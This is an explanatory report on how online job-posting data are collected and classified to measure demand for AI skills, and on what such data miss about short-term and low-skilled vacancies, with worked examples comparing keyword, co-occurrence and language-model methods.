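# What job-posting data show about demand for AI skills, and what they miss about short-term and low-skilled vacancies

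## What job-posting data are, and how they differ from vacancies and hires

Job-posting data are computer-readable records that companies, job boards and public agencies compile from large numbers of online job advertisements. A record usually holds the job's date, place, employer and occupation, and the skills the employer asked for. Economists use these records to follow the demand for labour and, in recent years, to study which employers want AI skills, which firms are adopting AI and where hiring is changing. The records are detailed and available almost immediately. But employers write advertisements to attract applicants rather than to produce statistics, and they fill many jobs without advertising them. Findings about AI based on these records therefore depend on how fairly the advertisements represent the work on offer.

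Researchers turned to job advertisements because their other sources are slow or leave out the content of jobs. Unemployment rates and benefit claims also move with seasons, disasters and recessions, which makes the effect of AI hard to isolate, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026). O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, gives every job in an occupation the same list of tasks. Its sample averages 71 observations per occupation, from a single point in time, according to Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander's *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025). Payroll records show who has a job but generally not what the job consists of. Advertisements describe the work, and *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses them to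 separate changes in which jobs employers hire for from changes in the tasks they ask for in comparable jobs.

Most advertisements also name the employer, so Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, could follow US firms from month to month and treat a firm's earlier request for AI expertise as a sign that it was using AI in its work. For Germany, Peede and Stops, in *Artificial intelligence technologies, skills demand and employment*, use the AI share of an establishment's advertisements in a similar way. Researchers can also search old advertisements for a skill that nobody was tracking when they were posted, which they can't do with an old survey that left the skill out. When Lightcast, the company whose database academics use most, added "Generative AI Agents" to its list of skills in January 2025, it also searched all its earlier advertisements for that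 skill, according to its *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*.

### Vacancies, postings and hires

A vacancy is a job that an employer is trying to fill, whether or not the employer advertises it. A posting is an online job advertisement. A hire is a person joining a payroll. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* sets a stricter test for vacancies in the official US survey, JOLTS: a specific position exists, the job could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting outside the establishment. An employer can meet the last condition with an internet notice, but also with a "help wanted" sign or by word of mouth.

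The number of postings can differ widely from the number of hires, as two invented employers show. A restaurant keeps one advertisement online all year and hires ten cooks and waiters through it as staff come and go. A software firm hires one engineer, who may live anywhere, and advertises the job separately in three cities. Together they have four postings and eleven hires, and the software firm accounts for 75 per cent of the postings but 9 per cent of the hires. Suppose the firm's advertisements ask for machine learning. Each is then an AI posting, meaning a posting that asks for at least one skill on a study's list of AI skills. The AI posting share, which is AI postings divided by all postings, is 75 per cent, although only one of the eleven new workers needs the skill.

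One advertisement can cover several vacancies, and one vacancy can appear in several advertisements. *Methodological issues related to the use of online labour market data* (Fabo and Mýtna Kureková, 2022) cites a Chinese platform where 20 million advertisements offered 105 million vacancies within four months, an average of more than five each. In the United States, an employer may advertise a single software engineering job in dozens of states. LMI on the Web's *Understanding How to Use Job Postings Better in Predicting Hiring Activity* gives this as a main reason why computing occupations made up 7 per cent of expired postings in one large collection in 2025 but only 4 per cent of workers' job changes.

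Some postings do not correspond to an open job. Workshift's *Job postings aren't jobs* mentions firms that advertise to collect résumés or after they have chosen a candidate. Employers also fill some jobs without posting them. Workshift cites research on JOLTS by Steven Davis and colleagues, which found that establishments with no vacancy at the end of a month made more than 40 per cent of the next month's hires. Workshift takes this as evidence that much hiring bypasses postings. That is probably only part of the explanation, because a month-end count also misses a job that opens on the 5th and fills on the 20th, even if the employer advertised it widely.

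The gap between postings and hiring matters for studies of individual firms. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026), which has postings up to July 2026, enters a zero for every month in which a firm has none, though the firm may still have hired without advertising. The study keeps only firms that averaged at least eight postings a month in 2024, so that Lightcast's coverage of them is adequate. This makes the zeros more reliable but leaves out most small employers.

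### How a commercial database is made

Lightcast, formerly Burning Glass Technologies, collects job advertisements from job boards and company websites, and counts more than 220,000 current and past sources. For each site, its staff write a program called a "spider" that visits regularly and copies the advertisements. Spiders make the most visits to sites that change frequently. New advertisements on sites scheduled for daily visits reach the database within 36 hours.

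Employers and job boards copy the same job from site to site, and Lightcast discards up to 80 per cent of the advertisements its spiders find as duplicates. Each spider skips what it has already collected from its own site. The company then compares fields such as job title, employer and location across sites, and treats matches within 60 days as one posting. An employer that placed the same advertisement on a different site every day for a year would count six times. This rule would merge three copies of the engineer's job on three job boards, but it might not merge advertisements for three cities, because the locations differ.

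It is hard for outsiders to judge how well vendors remove duplicate postings. In a 2019 comparison summarised by Meisenbacher and colleagues, a University of Virginia team found that 29 per cent of the Burning Glass records were duplicates. The figure is old, but Workshift complains that vendors still do not publish their error rates.

In a further cleaning step, Lightcast removes about 1 per cent of the data each month, including pyramid schemes and spam in areas such as gig work and trucking. It then codes up to 70 items per posting. It strips endings such as "Inc." from employers' names and matches the names to a list of known companies, usually assigning a subsidiary to its parent. Each company has one industry code, so a supermarket chain's posting for a programmer counts as retail. Lightcast codes occupations with hand-written rules, and with a machine-learning model where no rule fits.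 Another model identifies skills, about 13 per posting according to an older version of Lightcast's methodology page. It uses the surrounding words to determine, for instance, whether "AWS" means Amazon Web Services or the American Welding Society.

Each of these steps can go wrong. Lightcast's occupation coder is a trade secret, but public tools give an idea of how difficult the coding is. Meisenbacher and colleagues ran their tool, which assigns occupation codes based on job titles, on millions of forms in which US employers had stated both a title and a code. Its codes matched the employers' in 72 per cent of cases at the broadest level of the official classification and in 47 per cent at the most detailed. Not all the mismatches are the tool's errors, because the average job title appeared under about 21 different detailed codes in those forms.

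For temporary work, Lightcast's defaults matter more than its models. If the employer does not mention working hours or the length of the contract, Lightcast records the job as full-time and permanent. It therefore records a six-week harvest job as permanent unless the text contains a phrase such as "seasonal" or "temp to hire".

### Job boards, public portals and the National Labor Exchange

A researcher can avoid some of this work by using a single job board, but the data then depend on who uses that board. *Estimating the number of entities with vacancies using administrative and online data* (2021) cites a finding that one board, CareerBuilder, carried 35 per cent of US vacancies. Indeed takes advertisements directly from employers and also gathers them from other sites. Its research arm, Indeed Hiring Lab, compared Indeed's postings with official figures and found that the two moved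 closely together in most of the countries it examined. The match in occupations was looser. The correlation between the occupational mix of postings and that of new hires ranged from 0.72 to 0.86 in five countries, including the United Kingdom and Germany, but was only 0.53 in Spain.

Public employment services receive vacancies directly from employers. In Germany, researchers have a dataset of advertisements that the Federal Employment Agency received between April 2019 and December 2023. It includes both those on the agency's public portal and those for which an employer had asked the agency to find candidates. Many European countries legally require employers to report vacancies to such a service (Napierala, Kvetan and Branka, 2022, *Assessing the representativeness of online job advertisements*). Where reporting is voluntary, the portal holds vacancies only from employers who chose to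 use it.

The US National Labor Exchange (NLx) is the nearest thing to a public version of Lightcast. The National Association of State Workforce Agencies (NASWA) and a non-profit employers' association founded it in 2007, and it took in 13.8 million new jobs in 2025, according to NASWA's *2025 NLx Year in Review* (2026). Federal contractors have to list their openings with state employment offices, and many use NLx to do so, which helps it cover large employers. Meisenbacher and colleagues describe its contributors as more than 300,000 employers that hire workers directly, which suggests that it includes few staffing agencies or the temporary jobs they fill. In the Virginia comparison, NLx had fewer records than Burning Glass, but only 6 per cent were duplicates. NLx is also more open, because researchers can obtain the text of the postings and test their coding on it, while Lightcast's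 customers mostly receive the finished codes.

### Stock and flow

The stock is the number of postings open on one day, and the flow is the number of new postings over a period. What links them is how long a posting stays up:

stock ≈ new postings per day × average days online

If a shop and a bank each post one new job advertisement a day, their flows of new postings are identical. But if the shop's advertisements stay online for 5 days and the bank's for 60, the shop has 5 open on any given day and the bank has 60. A researcher who counts the stock of open postings will conclude that the bank is hiring twelve times as much.

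Official and commercial figures include both stocks and flows. JOLTS measures vacancies as a stock, on the last business day of the month, and hires as a flow over the whole month. Lightcast's "newly posted" series is a flow. Its "active" series includes every posting live at any time in the month, so it is larger than the stock on any single day. An advertisement leaves the active series when Lightcast's web crawler no longer finds it, or after 120 days at most; the older methodology page gave a limit of 60 days for a single advertisement. NLx files postings by the month they close, so Meisenbacher and colleagues had to work backwards to find the months each had been open. Half of Fortune 500 companies' postings in NLx last 37 days or less.

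Comparing postings with official vacancies therefore requires a conversion, and the result depends on the durations used. After one such adjustment, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) put Burning Glass postings at roughly 85 per cent of JOLTS vacancies in 2016. Lightcast now gives an average of 99.1 per cent since 2013. Both figures compare totals, so they do not measure coverage, which is the share of vacancies of a given kind that appear in the data. A database with 99 postings for 100 vacancies might contain only 60 of those vacancies. The other 39 postings could be duplicates or advertisements without a real vacancy.

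### The official benchmarks

Researchers compare the make-up of the postings with official statistics to find out which jobs are missing. They can use three kinds of statistics, but none is quite what they need.

Employer surveys such as JOLTS, which randomly samples about 21,000 US establishments, measure vacancies directly and include jobs that no one advertises online. But JOLTS covers only nonfarm employers, so it misses seasonal farm work, which is also missing from many job boards. It has no breakdown by occupation. New establishments take about a year to enter the sampling frame, and until then the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates their vacancies with a model. The response rate fell from 68 per cent in April 2014 to about 33 per cent a decade later, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. The drop alone does not prove the results wrong, because response rates are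 a poor guide to bias, as the Bureau points out. The equivalent survey in the European Union uses different methods in different countries, and Napierala and colleagues found that France and Italy did not report a total number of vacancies.

Labour force surveys question households, and they do record occupation. Napierala and colleagues used the number of people who had started a job within the previous three months as a proxy for the quarter's vacancies. This count omits vacancies that employers never filled, and it can include hires that never needed a posting, such as US school staff who return to the same employer each autumn. Response rates for these surveys are also falling, and GAO, the US Congress's audit office, warned in June 2026 of the risk to data quality.

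Counts of people employed in each occupation offer the finest detail, but they measure jobs that people already hold. If two occupations each have 100 workers, and people stay for five years in the first but six months in the second, the first needs 20 hires a year and the second 200. An economist who adjusts postings to match employment would show the two occupations as equally in demand, even though the second needs ten times as many hires.

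Napierala and colleagues conclude that neither the postings nor the two European surveys allow a precise estimate of the number of vacancies. A poor match between postings and a benchmark can therefore reflect errors in either one. *How well do online job postings match national sources* found that Lightcast's postings in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States matched official figures considerably better by region than by occupation or sector.

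### Three meanings of "short"

Writers on job postings use "short" to describe how long a job lasts, how long its advertisement stays online or how long the advertisement's text is, and each kind of shortness affects the data differently.

A short-term vacancy is one for a job of limited duration, such as seasonal, agency or casual work, but its posting can stay up for a long time. Napierala and colleagues observe that employers often advertise seasonal jobs well before they report them as vacancies. For example, a ski resort may advertise in August for jobs that begin in December. Under the 30-day rule in JOLTS, it would then have postings but no official vacancies.

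A short-lived posting is online for only a few days, however long the job itself lasts. For example, a hospital might advertise a permanent nursing job and fill it over a weekend. A web crawler can miss a posting that appears and disappears between two visits. Even when the crawler finds such postings, they add little to a count of the postings online at a given time, because each is up so briefly.

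A short advertisement lists few skills or none. "Cook wanted, apply inside" may be for a permanent job and stay online for months. The database will include the posting, but the software will have almost nothing to extract from it. Workshift reports that a typical advertisement runs to about 1,000 words, of which fewer than 200 arguably concern skills, and that some are virtually bare. A researcher who searches the text for AI skills will count a bare advertisement as a job that needs none, even if the employer needed them but did not list them.

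## How an advertisement is counted as demand for AI skills

Researchers have to infer from an advertisement's text whether a job involves AI, because employers do not label AI jobs as such. Most search for terms from a list of AI skills. Some score every skill by how often employers ask for it alongside machine learning and similar skills, and others use language models to sort the passages that mention AI. In the United States only about one posting in twenty mentions AI, so adding or dropping a few common terms can change the result considerably.

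### Keyword lists

Studies that use a keyword list usually count an advertisement as an AI posting if it contains one match. *AI and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2021), which covers US employers from 2010 to 2018, looked for 35 terms among the skills that Burning Glass had coded in each posting. The terms range from whole fields, such as machine learning and computer vision, to statistical techniques such as random forests and software such as Keras, but do not include "artificial intelligence". The study also has a broader measure, which counts every skill that Burning Glass grouped under machine learning, artificial intelligence, natural language processing or data science. Acemoglu and colleagues prefer the narrow list because the broad one may pick up ordinary IT work.

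Lightcast's own list is much longer, with more than 350 AI skills in nine clusters, and a posting that mentions any one of them counts as an AI job (Magrini, 2025, *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?*). *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2026) uses a Lightcast category with 279 skills, so two studies based on "Lightcast's AI skills" may not count the same postings. Castaneda and colleagues also repeated their analysis of job benefits with a minimum of two and then three AI skills per posting, and the results were broadly the same. This suggests that their findings on how AI jobs differ from other jobs don't depend much on the minimum, but it doesn't validate the number of AI jobs, which a higher minimum can only lower.

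For Germany, Peede and Stops built a dictionary of AI skills, starting with terms from the literature and the web. They then used word embeddings, a technique that places words used in similar contexts close together, to find further terms in the advertisements, and had three experts review the suggestions. The dictionary has 231 skills and 474 search terms, because one skill can go by several names.

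They looked for these terms only in the part of the advertisement that describes the job. They trained a classifier to find that part, using 1,182 advertisements in which they had marked it by hand. A program then reduced the words in the job description and the search terms to their stems, so that grammatical endings would not prevent a match, and looked for exact matches. If the classifier works properly, an advertisement for a receptionist is not counted as an AI posting just because the company praises its own AI products at the top.

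### Co-occurrence scoring

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, object that any such list is arbitrary. It can include terms that have little to do with AI and miss real AI skills, especially new ones. They begin with only four core terms: artificial intelligence, machine learning, natural language processing and computer vision. They then use the Burning Glass postings to score about 15,000 skills by how often each appears together with a core term:

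score of a skill = postings that ask for the skill and have a core AI term among their skills or in the job title ÷ all postings that ask for the skill

TensorFlow, a software library for machine learning, has a score of 0.9, which means that about 90% of the postings that list it also contain a core term. Microsoft Office has a score of 0.003. A posting's score is the average score of all the skills it lists, and a posting counts as AI-related if its score is above 0.1. Babina and colleagues chose this cut-off after inspecting postings by hand, and their main results also hold with cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.15.

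Suppose a posting asks for TensorFlow (0.9), data modelling (0.04), quantitative analysis (0.03) and Microsoft Office (0.003). Its score is:

(0.9 + 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.003) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.24

The advertisement counts as an AI posting because it mentions TensorFlow. Without TensorFlow, its average would be about 0.02, too low to count. The method doesn't require anyone to list TensorFlow as an AI skill in advance, and it separates machine-learning jobs from ordinary data analysis fairly well.

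However, averaging can exclude a posting that lists only one AI skill among many others. Machine learning always scores 1, because every posting that lists it contains a core term. If a posting lists machine learning and nine skills that score as low as Microsoft Office, the average is 0.103 and the posting counts. With a tenth such skill, the average falls to 0.094 and the posting no longer counts. The US postings that Castaneda and colleagues analysed list about 14 skills each on average, so many postings with a single AI skill will fall below the cut-off. This suits researchers looking for AI specialists, but it is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know whether AI is spreading into bookkeeping or sales.

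The two approaches can still give similar totals across a whole economy. For 2018, Babina and colleagues found that 0.8 per cent of postings by publicly listed US firms were AI-related, while Acemoglu and colleagues found about 0.6 per cent for all US vacancies. Listed firms placed 38 per cent of all postings but about half of the AI-related ones, so their AI share was roughly 1.3 times the overall share, and 0.8 divided by 1.3 is about 0.6. The difference in which firms were counted is therefore enough to explain the gap, even though the two methods would classify many individual postings differently.

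### Language-model classification

Neither method takes account of what an employer writes about AI. Indeed Hiring Lab tried to do this for several hundred thousand US postings from July 2024 to June 2025. It first selected postings using a list of 591 keywords, including "deep learning" and "vibe coding" (writing software by describing it to an AI model). It then extracted the words around each mention and analysed them with BERTopic, a program that uses a language model to convert passages into numbers and groups those with similar meanings. This produced 27 themes, which a second language model described. Hiring Lab merged the themes into five categories and assigned each posting to only one.

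"Core AI development and use" accounted for 52 per cent of the postings. In another 13.6 per cent, the employer described AI tools for recruitment, such as a text-messaging service for applicants. About 1 per cent were for drivers whose vehicles would be matched with loads by an AI system. Two other categories, systems design and AI-powered services such as chatbots, were also small. Roughly a quarter of the postings had no clear theme, often because the employer had written something like "we are an AI-first company" without giving details.

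These categories do not separate people who build AI from people who use it. An engineer who trains models and a marketing manager who writes prompts both belong to the "core" category. The consultancy PwC separates them by the skills listed in the posting. Md Nur, in *Jobs requiring AI skills command pay premiums in Singapore*, reports that 82 per cent of Singapore's AI-related postings in 2025 were for users, as PwC defines them. But that definition includes data analytics, which many employers wanted long before they were interested in AI.

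The quarter of mentions without a clear theme can also be interpreted in more than one way. Axios' *The labor market's surprising bright spot* (2026) describes them as "performative". Some certainly are, but BERTopic can leave a passage ungrouped because few others resemble it, so this group may also include unusual but genuine uses of AI. Hiring Lab acknowledges that some of these employers may be introducing AI without explaining how.

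It is hard to tell how much more accurate language models are than keywords, because studies seldom test both on the same postings. Castaneda and colleagues did, but for remote work rather than AI. Their keywords at first produced many false matches, because employers had begun to include a "remote work" field and fill it in with "no". After the researchers added long lists of exclusions, the keyword labels matched a language model's in 94 per cent of cases. The F1 score, which penalises both false matches and missed ones, was lower, at 0.805 out of 1. Simple agreement would be an even weaker test for AI, because if 4 per cent of postings involve AI, a program that labels every posting as unrelated to AI is right in 96 per cent of cases.

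### One advertisement, four answers

Suppose a freight company advertises for an accounts assistant who will not work with AI. The advertisement begins, "Machine learning drives everything we do," then describes invoicing, filing and customer emails, and asks for eleven office skills, such as bookkeeping and Microsoft Office. Suppose also that Burning Glass's software codes machine learning as a twelfth skill, and that each office skill scores 0.003.

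| Method | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow list of Acemoglu and colleagues | AI posting | Machine learning is on the list |
| German dictionary of Peede and Stops | Not an AI posting | The phrase is outside the job description |
| Co-occurrence score of Babina and colleagues | Not an AI posting | (1 + 11 × 0.003) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.086, which is below 0.1 |
| Themes of Indeed Hiring Lab | Mentions AI, probably with no clear theme | The passage describes only the company |

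Now suppose the company replaces its opening line with a statement that the assistant will check invoices "that our machine learning system flags as doubtful". Under the German dictionary, the advertisement would now count as an AI posting, and Indeed's method would probably put the job in the core category, the same category as the jobs of the engineers who built the system. The co-occurrence score would stay at 0.086. But if the company then cut its list of office skills from eleven to eight, the score would rise to 0.114 and the posting would count as AI-related, although the job had not changed.

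### Why two German studies differ: 0.22 and 0.58 per cent

Peede and Stops found that the AI share of job advertisements in Germany was 0.217 per cent in 2019. They suggest two reasons why this is lower than the 0.58 per cent that a 2021 study by Büchel and colleagues found for the same country and year.

One possible reason for the gap is the definition of AI skills. Büchel and colleagues also counted terms only indirectly connected to AI, such as the programming language Python and Microsoft's cloud service Azure. They also used software that recognises likely skill names in a text, which added further terms "somewhat related" to AI. Relatively few such postings could produce the gap. If 217 of 100,000 postings name a skill from the strict dictionary, another 363 that ask for Python or Azure but for none of the strict terms would raise the share from 0.217 to 0.58 per cent.

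The other possible reason is the sample. Peede and Stops used advertisements from the Federal Employment Agency, left out temporary work agencies, and weighted each advertisement by its number of vacancies. The mix of industries and skill levels was close to that in Germany's official vacancy survey, although information and communication technology was slightly under-represented in 2015. A sample with a larger proportion of jobs for highly qualified people would have a higher AI share even with the same dictionary. Suppose that 2 per cent of highly complex jobs ask for AI skills, but only 0.05 per cent of other jobs do. The overall AI share would be about 0.23 per cent if 9 per cent of the advertisements were for highly complex jobs, and about 0.58 per cent if 27 per cent were.

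In this example, the second sample would have to contain three times as many highly complex jobs, a large difference between two collections from one country. Python, however, is a very common requirement in IT jobs. The definition is therefore probably the more important reason, but only testing both sets of terms on the same advertisements could settle it.

The gap also affects comparisons between countries. Peede and Stops note that their share is well below the US figure of about 0.6 per cent for 2018, and take this as a sign that Germany was at an early stage of adopting AI. By the looser German definition, Germany was almost level with the United States a year later. The low German figure could therefore result as much from the strict dictionary as from slow adoption.

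### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a posting counted as AI demand although the employer wants no AI skill. False positives can come from mentions of AI in descriptions of the company or the hiring process. Indeed Hiring Lab found that 95 per cent of AI mentions in postings for food preparation jobs concerned recruiting tools, as did around 70 per cent of those in postings for nurses and medical technicians. A rise in the AI share of restaurant postings would therefore most likely reflect a change in how restaurants recruit, rather than in what they want from cooks.

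A posting may also mention AI because the law requires it. Ontario now requires many employers to disclose in their advertisements any use of AI to screen applicants. Wilson (2026), in *Ontario*, reported in July that the share of the province's postings mentioning AI had tripled. Some of that increase may come from these notices rather than from demand for AI skills.

Some false positives come from the lists themselves. The German dictionary includes "Applicant Tracking System" (software for managing job applications), "Business intelligence", "Servo Drives/Motors" and Matplotlib, a tool for drawing charts. Since one match is enough, an advertisement for a personnel clerk who handles applications could count as an AI posting. These are surprising entries in a dictionary meant to keep false positives to a minimum. They could affect the result because only about one German vacancy in 460 counted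 as AI-related in 2019, so a modest number of business-intelligence jobs would noticeably raise the total.

False negatives are postings that the method misses although the employer does want AI skills. New products are a common cause. Dynamic Business' *Show your work(flow)* reports that in September 2026, mentions of Anthropic's model Claude on the Australian job board SEEK had risen by 274 per cent in a quarter, and mentions of Google's Gemini by 156 per cent. Mentions of "agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, had nearly tripled in a year. The German dictionary includes ChatGPT and GPT-4, but neither Claude nor Gemini. This did not matter in a study of advertisements from 2015 to 2019, but anyone who reused the dictionary today would miss postings that mention only the newer names. Adding those names can produce false matches, because Claude may also be the name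 of the contact person in an advertisement.

Missing product names are probably less of a problem for most current keyword lists than they seem. In Indeed's US sample, nearly 74 per cent of the AI-related postings used the plain term "AI", and only 2 per cent mentioned ChatGPT. A list that includes "AI" will therefore find most of these postings, but also many that mention AI only in company boilerplate. Acemoglu and colleagues' narrow list avoids much of the boilerplate but would now miss many employers who ask for AI skills in general terms.

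Co-occurrence scoring does not fully solve the problem of new tools either. If marketing departments ask for Claude together with copywriting and social media, but not with machine learning or AI, Claude will get a low score. The method works best when a technology's users are specialists in it, which was more often true of TensorFlow in 2018 than of chatbots in 2026. Some employers also use AI but mention neither a tool nor a skill. The Institute for Adult Learning analysed about 15.3 million postings from Singapore and the United States and found that employers increasingly treat AI as part of their tools and workflows rather than as a separate skill.

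Adding new terms to a list of AI skills complicates comparisons over time. According to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026), Lightcast updates its AI list every year, and the list now includes AI ethics and governance. Lightcast can search its old advertisements for newly added skills, so a series calculated with a single version of the list is consistent. Comparing last year's published figure with this year's is riskier, because part of the change may come from the new terms.

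### AI posting shares in 2025 and 2026

Recent figures come from several organisations that count different things. Castaneda and colleagues count postings that ask for at least one of 279 Lightcast skills. The Indeed Hiring Lab tracker counts postings that mention AI or a related keyword, whether or not the employer asks for a skill, so it does not strictly measure an AI posting share. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) and Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Snapshot* (2026) give its latest values. TechBuzz Ireland (2026) reports Indeed's figure for Ireland, and HRD's *Singapore job ads seeking AI skills up in January* reports Indeed's figure for Singapore.

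In November 2026, Singapore's Skills and Workforce Development Agency (SWDA) also published official figures in a report based on more than 300,000 postings a year. Fok's *Human judgment grows in importance as AI skills demand rises across jobs* (2026) and AsiaOne's *About 60% of AI-linked job postings in 2025 were for non-tech roles* (2026) summarise the report.

| Country and period | Share of postings | What counts | Source |
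|---|---|---|---|
| US, end of 2025 | nearly 3.5% | At least one Lightcast AI skill | Castaneda and colleagues |
| US, end of 2025 | 4.2% | Any mention of AI or a related keyword on Indeed | Indeed Hiring Lab |
| US, end of February 2026 | nearly 5% | As above | Indeed Hiring Lab |
| US, April 2026 | 5.4% | As above | Indeed Hiring Lab |
| Ireland, January 2026 | about 10% | A reference to AI on Indeed | TechBuzz Ireland |
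| Singapore, 2025 | 4% | A mention of AI skills, SWDA data | Fok |
| Singapore, first quarter of 2026 | 5.3% | As above | Fok |
| Singapore, 2025 | 5.3% | AI skills by PwC's definition, for users and developers | PwC |
| Singapore, January (probably 2026) | around 23% | A mention of AI in the job description on Indeed | HRD |

The three US figures from Indeed are comparable and show a rapid rise within a few months, but the kind of AI mentioned has changed. Up to early 2022, growth came mainly from machine learning and modelling jobs. Employers then cut back on those roles and the share fell. In mid-2023, demand for generative AI skills began to push it up again. The Lightcast series of Castaneda and colleagues is also comparable over time. It rose from between 1 and 1.5 per cent before late 2022 to nearly 3.5 per cent.

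Indeed's figure for the end of 2025 is higher than Lightcast's, as one would expect, because it includes postings that only mention AI. If 52 per cent of the mentions still concerned building or using AI, as in Hiring Lab's earlier sample, only about 2.2 per cent of all US postings on Indeed mentioned AI in that way. Indeed's figure of 5.7 per cent for November 2025 is the share of firms with at least one AI posting, not the share of postings.

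In SWDA's separate series for Singapore, the share of AI postings was 3.6 per cent in 2022, 4 per cent in 2025 and 5.3 per cent in early 2026. The last increase may be partly seasonal, because the 2026 figure covers a single quarter and the 2025 figure a whole year. Between 2022 and 2025 the growth was in middle and senior roles, where the share rose from 3.8 to 4.4 per cent, while for junior roles it stayed at about 3.4 per cent. About 60 per cent of the AI postings in 2025 were for jobs outside technology, most often in finance and accounting, architecture and construction, and maintenance and facilities.

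For 2025, PwC's share is 5.3 per cent and SWDA's is 4 per cent. SWDA's figure for early 2026 is also 5.3 per cent, but only by coincidence. The two evidently used very different collections of postings. PwC reports that its share rose by two percentage points in 2025, from 3.3 per cent, or roughly 30,000 extra postings. If the total number of postings was about the same in both years, it must have been around 1.5 million, five times as many as SWDA examined.

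Indeed's much higher figure for Singapore is best compared with Indeed's figures for other countries. Even then, part of the difference arises because technology firms account for an unusually large share of Singapore's postings.

Recent Australian reports give growth rates more often than levels, though Dynamic Business reports that AI-related jobs made up 1.10 per cent of new listings on the recruitment platform Employment Hero. Dynamic Business' *What SEEK's new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking* reports that SEEK advertisements mentioning AI skills rose by 72.6 per cent in the year to October 2026, while total advertisements fell by 6.4 per cent. The AI share of SEEK advertisements therefore grew by about 84 per cent (1.726 ÷ 0.936 ≈ 1.84). Even if the number of AI advertisements had not changed, the fall in the total would have raised their share by about 7 per cent.

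## What AI-related advertisements reveal about firms' technology projects

A growing AI posting share shows that employers want AI skills. Many economists also treat a firm's AI postings as a sign that it is using AI in its work, mainly because they have no comprehensive record of which firms do. They reason that a firm needs specialists before it can build or adapt a new technology, so its advertisements may point to a project years before the results appear in its accounts.

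Economists have applied the same reasoning to older technologies. Enghin Atalay and Sarada studied 5.2 million advertisements from three US newspapers between 1940 and 2000, according to a summary by the Philadelphia Fed. They classified job titles as old or new based on when they mostly appeared during that period, so "comptometer operator" (someone who worked a mechanical calculator) is old and "web developer" is new. Firms that advertised newer kinds of job tended to grow faster in sales and labour productivity, obtain more patents and do more research. But a new job title does not always mean new technology. Demand for medical billers, another of the new titles, may owe as much to changes in health insurance as to computers.

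### From specialists to adoption

Alekseeva, Giné and colleagues (2020) argue in *AI Adoption and Firm Performance* that job advertisements are a better guide to firms' AI projects than to their other IT projects, because a firm has to fit AI to its own data and needs, which takes specialists. They give two examples from Barcelona. The newspaper La Vanguardia used AI to estimate how many copies to send to each newsstand, and its operations improved within a quarter. The football club FC Barcelona used AI to predict demand for each match, but it also had to create a central market through which club members could pass tickets to outsiders. An advertisement for an AI specialist might have revealed either project, but not how much reorganisation it would require.

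Acemoglu and colleagues build the link between specialists and adoption into a simple model:

AI services = the smaller of AI capital and in-house AI workers

AI capital here means the machines or algorithms that an establishment buys. An establishment with ten units of capital and workers to run only six of them gets six units of service, so it has to recruit whenever it expands its use of AI. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that AI postings will understate AI use if establishments can bring in outside contractors instead.

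Job advertisements do not always show whether a firm has adopted AI. Suppose an insurer plans a system that checks claims. Its advertisements will point to the project only if it recruits for it, rather than retraining staff or paying a supplier, and names the skills in the text. If the insurer then fails to find the people or finish the system, a researcher relying on the advertisements will mistakenly record the plan as adoption.

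Inferring a firm's projects from its advertisements also assumes that the new staff will work for the employer that advertised. Peede and Stops therefore left out temporary work agencies, which had posted about 30 per cent of the vacancies in their German data. Finally, comparing two insurers means assuming that both describe their jobs equally thoroughly.

### Checks against résumés and IT spending

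The most direct check compares a firm's advertisements with the people it employs. Babina and colleagues obtained the career histories of 535 million people worldwide, including about 64 per cent of the US workforce in 2018, from the data company Cognism. They searched each person's job titles, job descriptions, patents, publications and awards for 67 AI terms. They then ranked publicly listed US firms by the share of employees who worked on AI and, separately, by the share of postings that were AI-related.

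The correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if they were identical and 0 if they were unrelated, rose from 0.27 in 2010 to 0.48 in 2018. When Babina and colleagues adjusted for industry, size and location, it was higher in both years, at 0.65 in 2010 and 0.50 in 2018.

Babina and colleagues describe the two measures as highly correlated, but a correlation of 0.48 is moderate. The measures were unlikely to match perfectly, because résumés cover everyone a firm employs and postings cover only the people it is looking for. Even so, many firms must rank much higher on one measure than on the other. Postings are therefore more reliable for comparing large groups of firms than for judging whether a particular firm has adopted AI. The check is also less independent than it seems, because Babina and colleagues took the 67 terms from their scoring of the postings. If they scored an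 ordinary skill as an AI skill, the same error could affect both measures.

Jensen and Schneider (2026), in *Digital skill adoption and employment dynamics*, compared firms' job postings with their IT spending. They had the full text of about 450,000 postings from 2008 to 2019 by private Danish firms outside the IT industry with more than 20 employees on average. They used language models to find digital skills in the text and sort them into eight groups, including "data science and AI". For about a quarter of their observations, they also had the firm's IT spending. Firms that spent the largest share of their sales on IT were more than twice as likely to seek data science and AI skills as firms that spent the smallest share, and nearly 60 per cent more likely to seek digital skills of any kind.

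This is good evidence that digital postings come from digital firms, but weaker evidence about AI. The spending figures cover all hardware and software, and the data science and AI group includes statistical programs such as R and Stata, which many economists use without doing AI work.

The other studies assume that AI postings reflect adoption, although some offer indirect support. Acemoglu and colleagues treated all of a firm's postings in one US local labour market as an establishment. They calculated each establishment's AI exposure by taking a score for how far AI could do the tasks of an occupation and averaging it over the occupations that the establishment advertised between 2010 and 2012. Establishments with exposure one standard deviation higher, about the difference between finance and mining, had roughly 16 per cent more growth in AI postings by 2016–2018. The result was robust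 with one published exposure score, less so with a second and unreliable with a third. AI postings thus tended to appear where AI was likely to be useful, but this does not prove that the establishments went on to use it.

Peede and Stops found a similar pattern in Germany. Establishments with higher AI exposure had a higher AI share in 2015, but exposure to ordinary software made no significant difference. This suggests that their AI postings did not just reflect general IT hiring.

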